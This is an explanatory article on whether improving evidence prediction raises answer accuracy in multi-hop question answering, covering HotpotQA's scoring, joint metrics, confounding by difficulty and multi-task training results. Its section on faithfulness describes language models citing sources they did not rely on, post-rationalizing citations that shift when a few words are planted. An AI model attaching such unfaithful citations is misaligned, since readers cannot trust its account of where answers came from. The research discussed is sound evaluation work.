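# Does Better Evidence Prediction Improve Answer Accuracy in Question Answering?

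## Answers, evidence and how each is scored

Question answering is a natural language processing task in which a computer system answers questions asked in ordinary language. Many systems also return the text or reasoning that supports the answer. Evaluators usually score the answer and its support separately, and the two scores often don't match.

*HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with both an answer and evidence. A member of the Seattle rock band Mother Love Bone died shortly before its album *Apple* came out, and the system must name the band that member had played in earlier. It is given two Wikipedia paragraphs, eight sentences in all.

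| No. | Article | Content of the sentence | Marked as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Return to Olympus* | This is the only album by Malfunkshun, an alternative rock band | yes |
| 2 | *Return to Olympus* | It came out after the band split up and after its singer, Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, died in 1990 | yes |
| 3 | *Return to Olympus* | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs and put them out on his own label | no |
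| 4 | Mother Love Bone | The band formed in Seattle in 1987 | yes |
| 5 | Mother Love Bone | It was active until 1990 | no |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped it rise in the Seattle music scene | yes |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of *Apple*, the debut album | yes |
| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album came out a few months later | no |

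The answer is Malfunkshun. Sentences 6 and 7 identify the musician as Andrew Wood, and sentences 1 and 2 connect Wood to Malfunkshun. Researchers call a question multi-hop when its writer intended it to need facts from two or more places in the text. A question's evidence is the passages, sentences or facts needed to answer it. The five sentences with a "yes" are this question's supporting facts, the sentences a human annotator marked as the evidence.

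A system that gets better at finding those five sentences will not necessarily get better at answering "Malfunkshun". Liang, Khot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* that researchers have often worked on the search for evidence separately from the answering, on the assumption that gains in search carry over to answers. That assumption is safer when a search step picks out passages and passes them to a reader, the model that takes a question and some text and produces the answer. If the paragraph about Malfunkshun never arrives, the reader can use only what it learned in training. The assumption is less safe when a single model outputs both an answer and a list of sentences, because nothing guarantees that the answer depends on the list.

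### The forms a rationale takes

A rationale is what a system offers to support its answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and sorted them into highlights (selected parts of the input), free text, and structured explanations, which follow a fixed form. Question-answering systems use versions of all three.

Selected sentences are the simplest to score, since a program can compare the system's list with the annotator's. They are also coarse. Sentence 2 in the example mentions a break-up, a death and two bands, and a system that returns it may have used any or none of this information. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report the usual criticism that these labels are too coarse to evaluate a model's reasoning in detail, because the task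 is a yes-or-no decision on each sentence and the sentences contain redundant information.

Fact triples are a finer-grained form of evidence. Each one has a subject, a relation and an object, and together they form a path from the question to the answer. For the Mother Love Bone question, the triples might be (Andrew Wood, died before release of, *Apple*), (Andrew Wood, member of, Mother Love Bone) and (Andrew Wood, earlier singer of, Malfunkshun). A system that produces these has at least identified the right people and bands and how they are related.

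Most users now see evidence as cited passages, which appear as numbered references or links in the answers of chatbots that search the web. Citations let readers check an answer, but readers still have to do the checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited reports written by 14 language models. Among the eleven proprietary models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Another language model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

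Written reasoning is the loosest form of evidence. Many current models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer. For example, a model might write that Wood died before *Apple* appeared and that he had sung in Malfunkshun, and conclude that the answer is Malfunkshun. There is no annotator's list for a program to match against the trace, so evaluators must judge the steps some other way.

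### How annotators marked the evidence

HotpotQA, the dataset behind the example, contains 112,779 questions. For most of them, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers the first paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles connected by a hyperlink. Answering such a question takes two steps. To find the birth date of Radiohead's singer, for example, a reader must learn that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up Yorke. Other questions compare two similar things, such as two basketball players, drawn from 42 curated lists. The workers wrote each question, which was meant to require both paragraphs, then gave the answer and marked the sentences that determine it.

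The test has two versions. In the "distractor" setting, the system receives the two original paragraphs shuffled among eight others that a keyword search found similar to the question. In the "full wiki" setting, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

Yang and colleagues collected supporting facts for two reasons. First, most earlier datasets gave a model the answer without showing where it came from, which made the underlying reasoning hard to learn. Marked sentences could serve as additional training material, and the baseline model did answer slightly better with them. Second, evaluators could compare the supporting facts a system produced with the annotated ones to measure how well it explained its answers. Much of the later confusion comes from treating these as one purpose, when a label can be useful in training but a poor test of explanation, or the reverse.

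Two later datasets changed what counts as evidence. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates and a database of facts. It provides triples as well as marked sentences, so a question about an earl's paternal grandfather comes with two "father" triples that lead from grandson to grandfather. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions whose wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. Each question comes with a written breakdown into steps and Wikipedia paragraphs for the individual steps. HotpotQA's own labels remain in use, for example in *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026), which carries them over into a version that spreads each question and its paragraphs across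 24 languages.

### Exact match and F1

Researchers usually score answers with two measures from *SQuAD* (2016), an older dataset of questions about single paragraphs. Exact match (EM) gives one point if the predicted answer is identical to a reference answer and zero otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before either comparison, the scoring program removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* (2026) describes almost the same procedure, including lower-casing and the removal of extra spaces.

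F1 combines two fractions. Precision (P) is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a system answers the running question with "the band Malfunkshun", the program drops "the", which leaves two words, one of them correct. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0, although most people would accept the answer.

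For evidence, Yang and colleagues applied the same formulas to sentences instead of words. Suppose the system returns sentences 1, 2 and 7. All three are on the annotator's list, so precision is 3/3. The list has five sentences, so recall is 3/5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75, and exact match is again 0. Yet these three sentences are arguably enough to answer the question. Sentence 7 links Wood's death to *Apple*, sentence 2 places Wood in the earlier band, and sentence 1 names that band. The annotator also marked the founding of Mother Love Bone in Seattle, but it contributes very little.

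Exact match is therefore much harsher on evidence, where a system must reproduce a whole set of sentences, than on a short answer. On the distractor test, the original HotpotQA baseline scored higher on answers than on evidence by exact match (45.5 versus 22.2), but lower by F1 (59.0 versus 66.6).

People do not reproduce each other's evidence reliably either. Yang and colleagues had new workers redo 1,000 questions and scored the original worker against the closest of the new responses. The original workers reached an answer F1 of 91.4, but they matched both the answer and the full set of supporting facts exactly on only 52.3% of questions. Workers agreed less about evidence than about answers, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be because choosing supporting facts is more subjective. Barati and colleagues also distinguish an annotated chain of facts from a necessary one, since a given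 model may not need the sentences an annotator marked.

Evaluations of search agents, language models that issue many queries before they answer, use coarser units of evidence but still score evidence and answers separately. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Human annotators verified an average of 6.1 documents per question as evidence. A language model judges whether each answer is correct. The benchmark separately records retrieval recall, the share of the evidence documents that the agent's searches returned, and the precision and recall of the documents the agent cites. With the same search tool, OpenAI's o3 had higher citation precision than GPT-5 (91.8% against 83.4%), but it had lower retrieval recall (73.2% against 79.0%) and answered fewer questions correctly (63.5% against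 70.1%). Which agent is better at evidence therefore depends on the measure. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also reports answer accuracy and evidence recall separately.

### Four outcomes

If we treat the answer and the evidence as each simply right or wrong, any response falls into one of four groups. These are invented responses to the Mother Love Bone question.

| Outcome | Answer | Sentences returned | How it could come about |
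|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Malfunkshun | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | The system identifies Wood and then Wood's earlier band |
| Only the answer right | Malfunkshun | 3, 5, 8 | The fact was in the model's training data, and the sentences are a loose match for "release" and "band" |
| Only the evidence right | Mother Love Bone | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | The system finds the right text but returns the band Wood joined later |
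| Both wrong | Pearl Jam | 3, 8 | The system mistakes Stone Gossard for the musician in the question |

Real responses are less clear-cut. If a system answers "Malfunkshun" and returns sentences 1, 2 and 7, exact match puts it in the second row with the lucky guess, even though its evidence is sufficient. Answering "the band Malfunkshun" with all five sentences falls in the third row because of one extra word. A count of right answers with wrong evidence therefore includes both models that ignored the text and models that left out an unnecessary sentence. To tell them apart, someone has to read the sentences or test how the model answers without them.

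### Plausible and faithful

Even a perfect evidence score does not show how the model arrived at its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation shows how the model made the prediction.

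Evidence scores measure agreement with annotators, so they are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) state in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, that agreement with human rationales does not establish that the model relied on them. They proposed separate tests for reliance, one of which deletes the rationale from the input and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human labels should have no part in judging faithfulness, because annotators record what a model ought to use.

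In the running example, a more faithful rationale can earn a much lower evidence score. A crude model that always answers with the first band name in the text would get the question right. A faithful rationale for that answer would be sentence 1 alone, which earns an evidence F1 of 0.33. If the model's developers then trained it to list all five supporting facts without changing how it picks answers, its evidence F1 would rise to 1, but its rationale would become less faithful.

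Citations have the same problem. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the fact from the document, or produced it from training and attached a matching source afterwards. The output is the same in both cases, so checking whether the document supports the statement cannot show which one happened.

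An experiment can sometimes show whether a model relied on the passage it cites. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a model answer questions from five passages, with citations. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran it again. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article on him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved in this way for 14.0% of claims on one set of Wikipedia-based questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two others, and 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. The planted words arguably gave the cartoon passage a little real support. The test also measures how easily a citation can be shifted, which is not quite the same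 as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Still, four copied words displaced a citation that would have passed any check of correctness.

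## What the arithmetic of the two scores allows

We can calculate how much better evidence could add to an answer score without knowing how the model works. Let e be the share of questions for which a system gets the evidence right. Let p1 be its answer accuracy on those questions, and p0 its answer accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy, A, is a weighted average of the two:

A = e·p1 + (1 − e)·p0

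If p1 and p0 stay fixed while e rises, then

gain in A = (p1 − p0) × gain in e.

Suppose e rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and p1 is 0.75. The gain in accuracy depends heavily on p0.

| p0 | Accuracy at e = 0.60 | Accuracy at e = 0.80 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73 | 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74 | 1 point |
| 0.20 | 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.53 | 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 | 11 points |

The same improvement in evidence raises answer accuracy eleven times as much for a system that usually fails without it. p0 might be high for several reasons. The model may know the answer from training, or the question may have only two possible answers. The dataset may contain a shortcut, a regularity that lets a model answer correctly without the intended reasoning. Or the scoring may be so strict that it counts usable evidence as wrong.

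Accuracy also cannot exceed p1, which is 0.75 here, even with perfect evidence. Starting from e = 0.60, a developer could gain at most 2 percentage points if p0 is 0.70, and at most 22 if p0 is 0.20.

All three quantities depend on what counts as right evidence. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system for HotpotQA that selects paragraphs, then sentences within them, and passes the result to a separate reader. It picked exactly the right paragraphs for 96.6% of questions but exactly the right sentences for only 65.9%. If we count paragraphs, e can rise by only 3.4 points, so accuracy can gain at most 3.4 points if the rates stay fixed. If we count sentences, e can rise by 34.1 points, but each point probably adds less accuracy. Many of the "wrong" lists probably miss or add a single sentence, and a reader can often answer from those, which raises p0.

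### When the two rates change

Holding p1 and p0 fixed is a strong assumption. It means that when a system starts finding the right evidence for a question, its chance of answering it correctly rises from p0 to p1. That need not happen if the model doesn't use the evidence it lists.

Suppose a system is tested on 100 questions and p0 is 0.20, the lower value. It has the right evidence for 60 questions and answers 45 of them correctly, along with 8 of the other 40. Its developers then train it to list evidence better. It now has the right evidence for 20 more questions, but none of its answers change. It was already answering 4 of those 20 correctly, so its accuracy with right evidence is now 49 out of 80, and p1 has fallen from 0.75 to 0.61. Overall accuracy stays at 0.53 instead of rising by the expected 11 points.

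Accuracy can also fall. With p0 at 0.70, the expected gain is a single point, and p1 only has to slip from 0.75 to 0.7375 to cancel it. If p1 drops to 0.70, overall accuracy is 0.70, three points lower than before the evidence improved. This could happen if, for example, training on evidence made the model slightly worse at reading. Writing e′ for the new value of e, the full change in accuracy is

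change in A = (p1 − p0) × change in e + e′ × change in p1 + (1 − e′) × change in p0.

The last two terms can easily outweigh the first when p1 − p0 is small.

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, provide a real case. They tested 27 combinations of search method, language model and dataset, and counted a search as successful only if its top five paragraphs included all the relevant ones. One of the datasets was FEVER, in which a model must decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. For the open model Apertus 8B, switching from keyword search to search by meaning raised the success rate from 45.6% to 60.3%. Accuracy went from 75.9% to 75.3%.

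If accuracy with the right paragraphs (p1) and without them (p0) had stayed fixed, overall accuracy should have risen by about 3 points. Calculated from the published figures, p1 fell by about 2.5 points and p0 by about 5. Most of the decline occurred because the model replied "I don't know" more often, whether or not it had the right paragraphs. When it had them and did answer, its accuracy barely changed (90.6% against 90.3%).

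On HotpotQA, the fixed-rate estimate was wrong in the other direction. Keyword search was the better method there, and for the same model it raised the success rate from 15.1% to 21.8%. The estimate implied a gain of 1.8 points in accuracy, but accuracy rose by 5.8. HotpotQA questions need two paragraphs. One possible explanation is that keyword search also found just one of the two more often, which would help the reader but doesn't count in an all-or-nothing measure of retrieval.

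### The share with both right

The share of questions with both the evidence and the answer right is e·p1. In the worked case with p0 at 0.70, this share rises from 0.45 to 0.60, while accuracy rises by one point. Out of every 100 questions, 20 newly have the right evidence. The system would have answered 14 of those correctly anyway, and now it answers 15 correctly. All 15 add to the combined score, although only one is an additional correct answer for the user.

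The two separate scores do not determine the combined one. They only set limits on it. If J is the share with both right, then

max(0, A + e − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, e).

The upper limit holds because J cannot exceed either score. The lower limit holds because two groups that add up to more than 100% of the questions must overlap. For A = 0.73 and e = 0.60, J can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.60, so very different systems can have the same two scores.

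| Share with both right | p1 | p0 | p1 − p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (lowest possible) | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| 0.45 (the worked case) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 (highest possible) | 1.00 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

A paper that reports only answer accuracy (A) and evidence accuracy (e) barely narrows the possible values of p1 − p0, the difference in answer accuracy between questions with correct evidence and questions with incorrect evidence. If it also reports J, the share of questions where both answer and evidence are correct, readers can calculate the two rates as p1 = J / e and p0 = (A − J) / (1 − e).

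HotpotQA's official scores include this third figure as joint exact match, the share of questions for which the answer and the whole set of supporting facts both match exactly. On the distractor setting's development questions, Yang and colleagues' original baseline scored 44.4% on answers, 22.0% on evidence and 11.6% on both, so p1 was about 0.53 and p0 about 0.42. If right answers and right evidence had been independent, the joint score would have been 9.8%. The best version of *Bactrainus* scored 75.1%, 65.9% and 51.7%, and independence would have given a joint score of 49.5%.

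Joint exact match more than quadrupled between the two systems, but in both it is only about two points higher than it would be if getting the answer right were independent of getting the evidence right. Nearly all of the rise comes from answers and evidence each improving, so it is weak evidence that answers now depend more on the evidence listed beside them.

The FEVER dataset's combined score is more lenient than HotpotQA's joint exact match. *Revealing the Importance of Semantic Retrieval for Machine Reading at Scale* (2019) describes it as giving a system a point for a correct label only if the system's list of at most five sentences contains all the annotated evidence. Extra sentences within that limit don't lower the FEVER score, whereas a single one reduces joint exact match to zero. Leaving out a required evidence sentence reduces both scores to zero.

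### Joint F1

HotpotQA also has a joint score with partial credit, and Schuff, Adel and Vu note in a paper discussed below that its leaderboard ranks systems by it. For each question, the scoring program multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, does the same for recall, and combines the two products:

joint P = answer P × evidence P

joint R = answer R × evidence R

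joint F1 = 2 × joint P × joint R / (joint P + joint R)

It then averages joint F1 over all questions.

Suppose a system gives the two partly right outputs scored earlier, with "the band Malfunkshun" as its answer and sentences 1, 2 and 7 as its evidence. Its joint precision is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, its joint recall is 1 × 3/5 = 0.6, and its joint F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55.

Barati and colleagues note in their work on XHotpotQA that joint F1 is not the product of the two F1 scores. In this example the product would be 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50. Joint F1 is higher, at 0.55, because the errors are of opposite kinds, with one extra word in the answer and two sentences missing from the evidence. If the system instead returned all eight sentences, both the answer and the evidence would contain too much. Evidence F1 would rise slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, but joint F1 would fall to 0.48.

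Evidence F1 can also rise while joint F1 falls if the evidence improves on wrongly answered questions but worsens on correctly answered ones. If an answer shares no words with the reference, its precision and recall are zero, so joint F1 is zero however good the evidence is. If the answer is perfect, joint F1 equals evidence F1, so any drop in evidence F1 lowers joint F1 by the same amount. In this invented example, neither answer changes.

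| Question | Answer | Evidence F1, before → after | Joint F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| B | wrong | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0 → 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.4 |

The more obvious cause is that the answers get worse. In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) redesigned an existing HotpotQA model so that the part that produces the answer receives only the sentences the model has selected as evidence. They called the new design Select & Forget.

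| Score (%) | Existing model | Select & Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Answer exact match | 49.48 | 46.09 |
| Answer F1 | 63.76 | 59.99 |
| Evidence exact match | 39.81 | 42.16 |
| Evidence F1 | 79.34 | 80.07 |
| Joint exact match | 22.28 | 22.78 |
| Joint F1 | 52.51 | 50.71 |

Evidence prediction improved on both measures, but answer prediction declined on both. Each model does better on one of the two joint scores, so a developer could cite an official score to support choosing either.

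Schuff and colleagues' more basic objection to joint F1 is that it compares the answer and the evidence with the annotations but never with each other. A system can get partial credit for an explanation that leaves out the sentence containing its answer. It gets no credit for a wrong answer if the explanation shows where that answer came from, although such an explanation would help a user catch the mistake.

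The limits on J also hold for joint F1, both for single questions and for averages. Joint F1 cannot be higher than answer F1 or evidence F1, or lower than their sum minus 1. The lower limit can be used to check published tables. One *Bactrainus* configuration has an answer F1 of 87.85, an evidence F1 of 89.21 and a joint F1 of 77.03, but the lowest possible joint F1 for those figures is 77.06. Rounding can't account for all of the difference, so at least one of the three numbers is probably a mistake. Such a mistake could explain why this configuration appears to have better answers but a lower joint score than another with the same evidence scores.

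### Why the difference in accuracy is not an effect

The difference p1 − p0 may reflect more than the benefit of having the right evidence, because the questions with right evidence may also differ from the others in ways that affect the answers, most likely in difficulty.

Suppose a system answers 200 questions, half easy and half hard. On easy questions, it gets the evidence right 90% of the time and the answer right 90% of the time. On hard questions, both figures are 30%. Within each group, getting the evidence right and getting the answer right are independent, so the system is equally likely to answer correctly with or without the right evidence.

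| Questions | Both right | Only evidence right | Only answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 hard | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| All 200 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

The system has the right evidence for 120 of the 200 questions and answers 90 of those correctly, or 75%. It answers 30 of the other 80 correctly, or 37.5%. The gap of 37.5 percentage points exists only because most of the questions with right evidence are easy. If a developer made the evidence perfect for every question, the fixed-rate formula would predict a rise in overall accuracy from 60% to 75%. Overall accuracy would instead stay at 60%, and p1, the accuracy on questions with right evidence, would fall from 75% to 60%.

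Gaps like this are common in published results, and some authors warn about them. In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026) studied questions about long chat histories, in which the relevant messages can be days apart. Their reader received ten messages per question. A language model acting as judge accepted 89.5% of the responses at least in part when those ten included every message annotators had marked as evidence, and 71.4% when they did not. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko decline to call the difference causal, because questions that are easier to answer may also be easier to find evidence for.

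The gap is much wider in *Learning to Search* (2026), which is about an agent that answers questions about images. The agent was right 70.4% of the time after a correct retrieval and 11.4% of the time after an incorrect one. To check whether the model already knew the answers, the researchers removed the retrieved text from cases where both retrieval and answer were correct, then asked again. Accuracy dropped substantially, which is good evidence that the model needed the text for many of those questions. But this doesn't show that the whole 59-point gap comes from retrieval. The test included only questions the agent had answered correctly, so accuracy couldn't rise, and it didn't measure how many of the failed questions the agent would have got right with the correct text.

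Another approach is to compare results only within questions of similar difficulty, or within a single question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) does this for a different relationship, between features of a reasoning trace and whether the answer is right, where the same problem arises. It calculates correlations within each difficulty level, and then among different traces for the same question. Shorter traces still tended to be more accurate. Pooling can hide a relationship as well as create one. Claude 3.7's traces showed no significant correlation across all of GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but did show one among the questions labelled "hard graduate".

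Comparing the 200 invented questions within difficulty levels would correctly show no gap. Real difficulty labels are cruder, so each level still mixes easier and harder questions. Comparing several attempts at the same question solves that problem, but the evidence and the answer can still share a cause. If a model misreads the question on one attempt, it will probably get both wrong.

The most direct test is to change the evidence and see how the answers change. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko also did this, running the same 108 multi-hop questions through an older search method and a new one. The number of questions with complete evidence rose from 36 to 38. The share of responses accepted at least in part rose from 75.0% to 77.8%, a gain of 2.8 points with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to +8.3, so it could easily be chance. Even if their 18-point gap were entirely causal, two more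 questions with complete evidence would add only about 0.3 points, or a third of one question. An experiment has to change the evidence for many more questions before an unchanged answer score means much.

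## Training readers to predict evidence as well as answers

Researchers have tried to improve answers by training a single model to predict both the answer and its supporting evidence. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and used fine-tuned readers, which are fairly small neural networks, usually pretrained on general text, that researchers trained further on one dataset such as HotpotQA. Large language models have since overtaken these readers, and the method is now routine. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which automatically generates practice tasks for AI agents that do machine learning research, includes a task in which the agent must build a HotpotQA system by minimising a weighted sum of an answer loss and a supporting-fact loss. The older experiments are still useful because several compare the same model with and without evidence training.

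### One encoder, two losses

In multi-task training, one model learns several tasks at once. Yang and colleagues' HotpotQA baseline has an encoder that turns the question and paragraphs into vectors, which two sets of output layers share. The first set predicts where the answer starts and ends in the text, or whether it is "yes" or "no". The second gives each sentence a probability of being a supporting fact.

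During training, a program compares both outputs with the annotations and computes a loss for each, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then adds the two:

L = L_answer + λ × L_evidence

Training adjusts the whole network to reduce L, and λ sets the weight of the evidence loss. Each loss is built from the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right output. If the model gives sentence 7 of the Mother Love Bone example a 0.9 probability of being evidence, that sentence adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the evidence loss. At a probability of 0.1, it would add about 2.30.

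No term in this sum compares the answer with the evidence, so a model can lower L by improving each prediction separately. The answer layers never receive the evidence layers' list of sentences, so evidence training can improve the answers only through the shared encoder.

There are good reasons to expect that training a model to predict evidence could improve its answers. Given only the reference answer "Malfunkshun", a model must work out which of the eight sentences lead there, whereas the labels identify five of them. An extra task can also act as a regulariser, which makes a network less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data. The model in *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) learns to select paragraphs, sentences and entities alongside the answer. Its entity loss serves only as a regulariser, because a separate part of the model produces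 the final answer without using the selected entity.

The two tasks can also conflict in the shared encoder. If the evidence loss is weighted by λ = 7, a change that cuts it by 0.02 and raises the answer loss by 0.10 still lowers the total by 0.04, so training will favour that change even though the answers get worse. Training on answers can also interfere with evidence prediction. *Identifying Supporting Facts for Multi-hop Question Answering with Document Graph Networks* (2019) points out that a jointly trained model is penalised less for choosing an unrelated sentence if it finds the right answer there, while a model trained only on evidence gets no such reduction.

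The labels may also be poor training data for predicting answers. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that the model that best reproduces human rationales is not necessarily the one that predicts best, and that not all human rationales contain enough information to make the prediction. They changed the loss functions to account for this and gained 3% in accuracy on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset in which a model can be asked to judge whether a proposed answer is true.

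*Why do you think that?* (2020) reports that, on the same dataset, training models on human rationales greatly improved their choice of evidence but left their best performance on judging answers unchanged. The models pick one sentence as a rationale, and the share of picks that matched the annotations rose in every group of cases. The largest rise, from 36.2% to 80.3%, was in cases where the model correctly rejected a false answer.

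### With and without the evidence loss

The simplest test is to retrain the model without the evidence loss. Yang and colleagues did this with their baseline and evaluated it on the 7,405 development questions in the distractor setting.

| HotpotQA baseline | Answer exact match | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers and evidence | 44.44 | 58.28 |
| Trained on answers only | 42.79 | 56.19 |

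Adding the evidence loss raised exact match by 1.65 points (about 120 more correct answers) and F1 by 2.1 points. By comparison, when the model was trained without the evidence loss, removing either self-attention (a mechanism that relates each word to the others) or 18,089 of the easier training questions lowered F1 by another 1.0 points. Yang and colleagues give one score per setting, so it isn't clear how much of the difference would appear in a second training run.

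Yang and colleagues also gave the model only the supporting facts to read, and its answer F1 rose to 66.98. Training on the labels had raised F1 by 2.1 points, about a fifth of the 10.8 points gained from perfect evidence. They concluded that their way of using the labels was "most likely suboptimal". The two gains may instead have different causes, since a model trained on the labels still has to find the relevant sentences among ten paragraphs, and a model given only the supporting facts does not.

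A later comparison, in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021), gave a more mixed result. The paper introduced QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 natural language processing papers. The question writers had read only the title and abstract of each paper. Other specialists then answered the questions from the full paper and marked the paragraphs they had used. About a tenth of the questions had no answer in the paper.

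The researchers fine-tuned a model that reads the whole paper and writes an answer, with and without a second loss for classifying each paragraph as evidence or not. These are the answer F1 scores:

| Type of answer | Test, without evidence loss | Test, with | Development, without | Development, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the paper | 30.96 | 29.97 | 26.07 | 24.62 |
| In the annotator's own words | 15.76 | 15.02 | 16.59 | 13.86 |
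| Yes or no | 70.33 | 68.90 | 67.48 | 63.64 |
| Unanswerable | 26.21 | 44.97 | 28.57 | 38.89 |
| All questions | 32.80 | 33.63 | 29.05 | 28.01 |

Dasigi and colleagues conclude that the evidence loss helps because it raised the overall score on the test questions by 0.8 points. On the development questions, however, the overall score fell by a point. Scores fell on both sets for all three types of answerable question, and the test gain came entirely from unanswerable questions.

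The evidence loss may have taught the model to recognise when no paragraph is relevant, or it may just have made the model reply "Unanswerable" more often. The second would raise the score on unanswerable questions and lower it on the rest, as happened here. A version of the model that saw only the question, not the paper, scored 66.67 on the unanswerable test questions, so a model can score high on them without reading the paper. Dasigi and colleagues also sorted 55 of the evidence-trained model's worst answers to answerable questions by type of error, and the most common error (34.5%) was replying "Unanswerable". They did not publish the same analysis for the model trained without the evidence loss, so the second explanation is likely but not certain.

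The larger version of the QASPER model was better at predicting evidence but much worse at answering questions. Its evidence F1 on the test set was 39.37, against 29.85 for the smaller version. Dasigi and colleagues therefore used the smaller version for their main answer results.

### Sentences, triples and altered questions

In 2023, Ho and colleagues ran a fuller version of this comparison. Their reader, based on the pretrained model BigBird, can learn three tasks: answering, marking supporting sentences, and predicting fact triples. For the triples, a separate program finds the names, dates and other entities in the text. The reader then predicts which relation, if any, holds between each ordered pair of entities. Ho and colleagues tried several ways of weighting the three losses and chose a weighted sum with weights of 1 for the answer, 4 for sentences and 15 for triples.

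The reader was trained in four ways on each of two datasets. 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) has 167,454 training questions. HotpotQA-small has only 3,671, because it includes only the HotpotQA questions for which another project had collected triples. All scores in this table are F1.

| Dataset | Trained to predict | Answer | Sentences | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | Answers only | 77.87 | – | – |
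| 2Wiki | Answers and sentences | 78.65 | 92.38 | – |
| 2Wiki | Answers and triples | 78.21 | – | 76.65 |
| 2Wiki | All three | 79.37 | 92.68 | 76.69 |
| HotpotQA-small | Answers only | 66.43 | – | – |
| HotpotQA-small | Answers and sentences | 69.03 | 91.00 | – |
| HotpotQA-small | Answers and triples | 69.08 | – | 31.31 |
| HotpotQA-small | All three | 69.44 | 90.88 | 31.05 |

Evidence training raised answer F1 by 1.5 points on 2Wiki and 3.0 points on HotpotQA-small. By exact match, the three-task model correctly answered about 197 more of the 12,576 development questions in 2Wiki than the answers-only model, and 17 more of the 917 in HotpotQA-small. The HotpotQA-small difference is small enough to be due to chance. Ho and colleagues trained with a fixed random seed, so they did not measure how much the scores vary from run to run.

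On HotpotQA-small, the reader was very good at predicting sentences but got the full set of triples right for only about 6.5% of questions. Even so, learning to predict triples improved its answers as much as learning to predict sentences did. The reader can't have been working out most of its answers from correct triples, because it rarely had a complete set. More likely, the extra task improved the encoder. In that case, the answers benefit from training on evidence, and how well the model ends up predicting the evidence matters much less.

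#### A weaker shortcut

Ho and colleagues then tested whether evidence training makes a reader rely less on shortcuts. Questions that compare two things make up 46% of 2Wiki, and their answers are mostly in the first sentence of a paragraph, so a reader can do well by favouring first sentences. To disturb this pattern, they added one or two sentences to every paragraph. Some were unrelated to the paragraph, and others were harmless remarks, such as that the film is a nice film.

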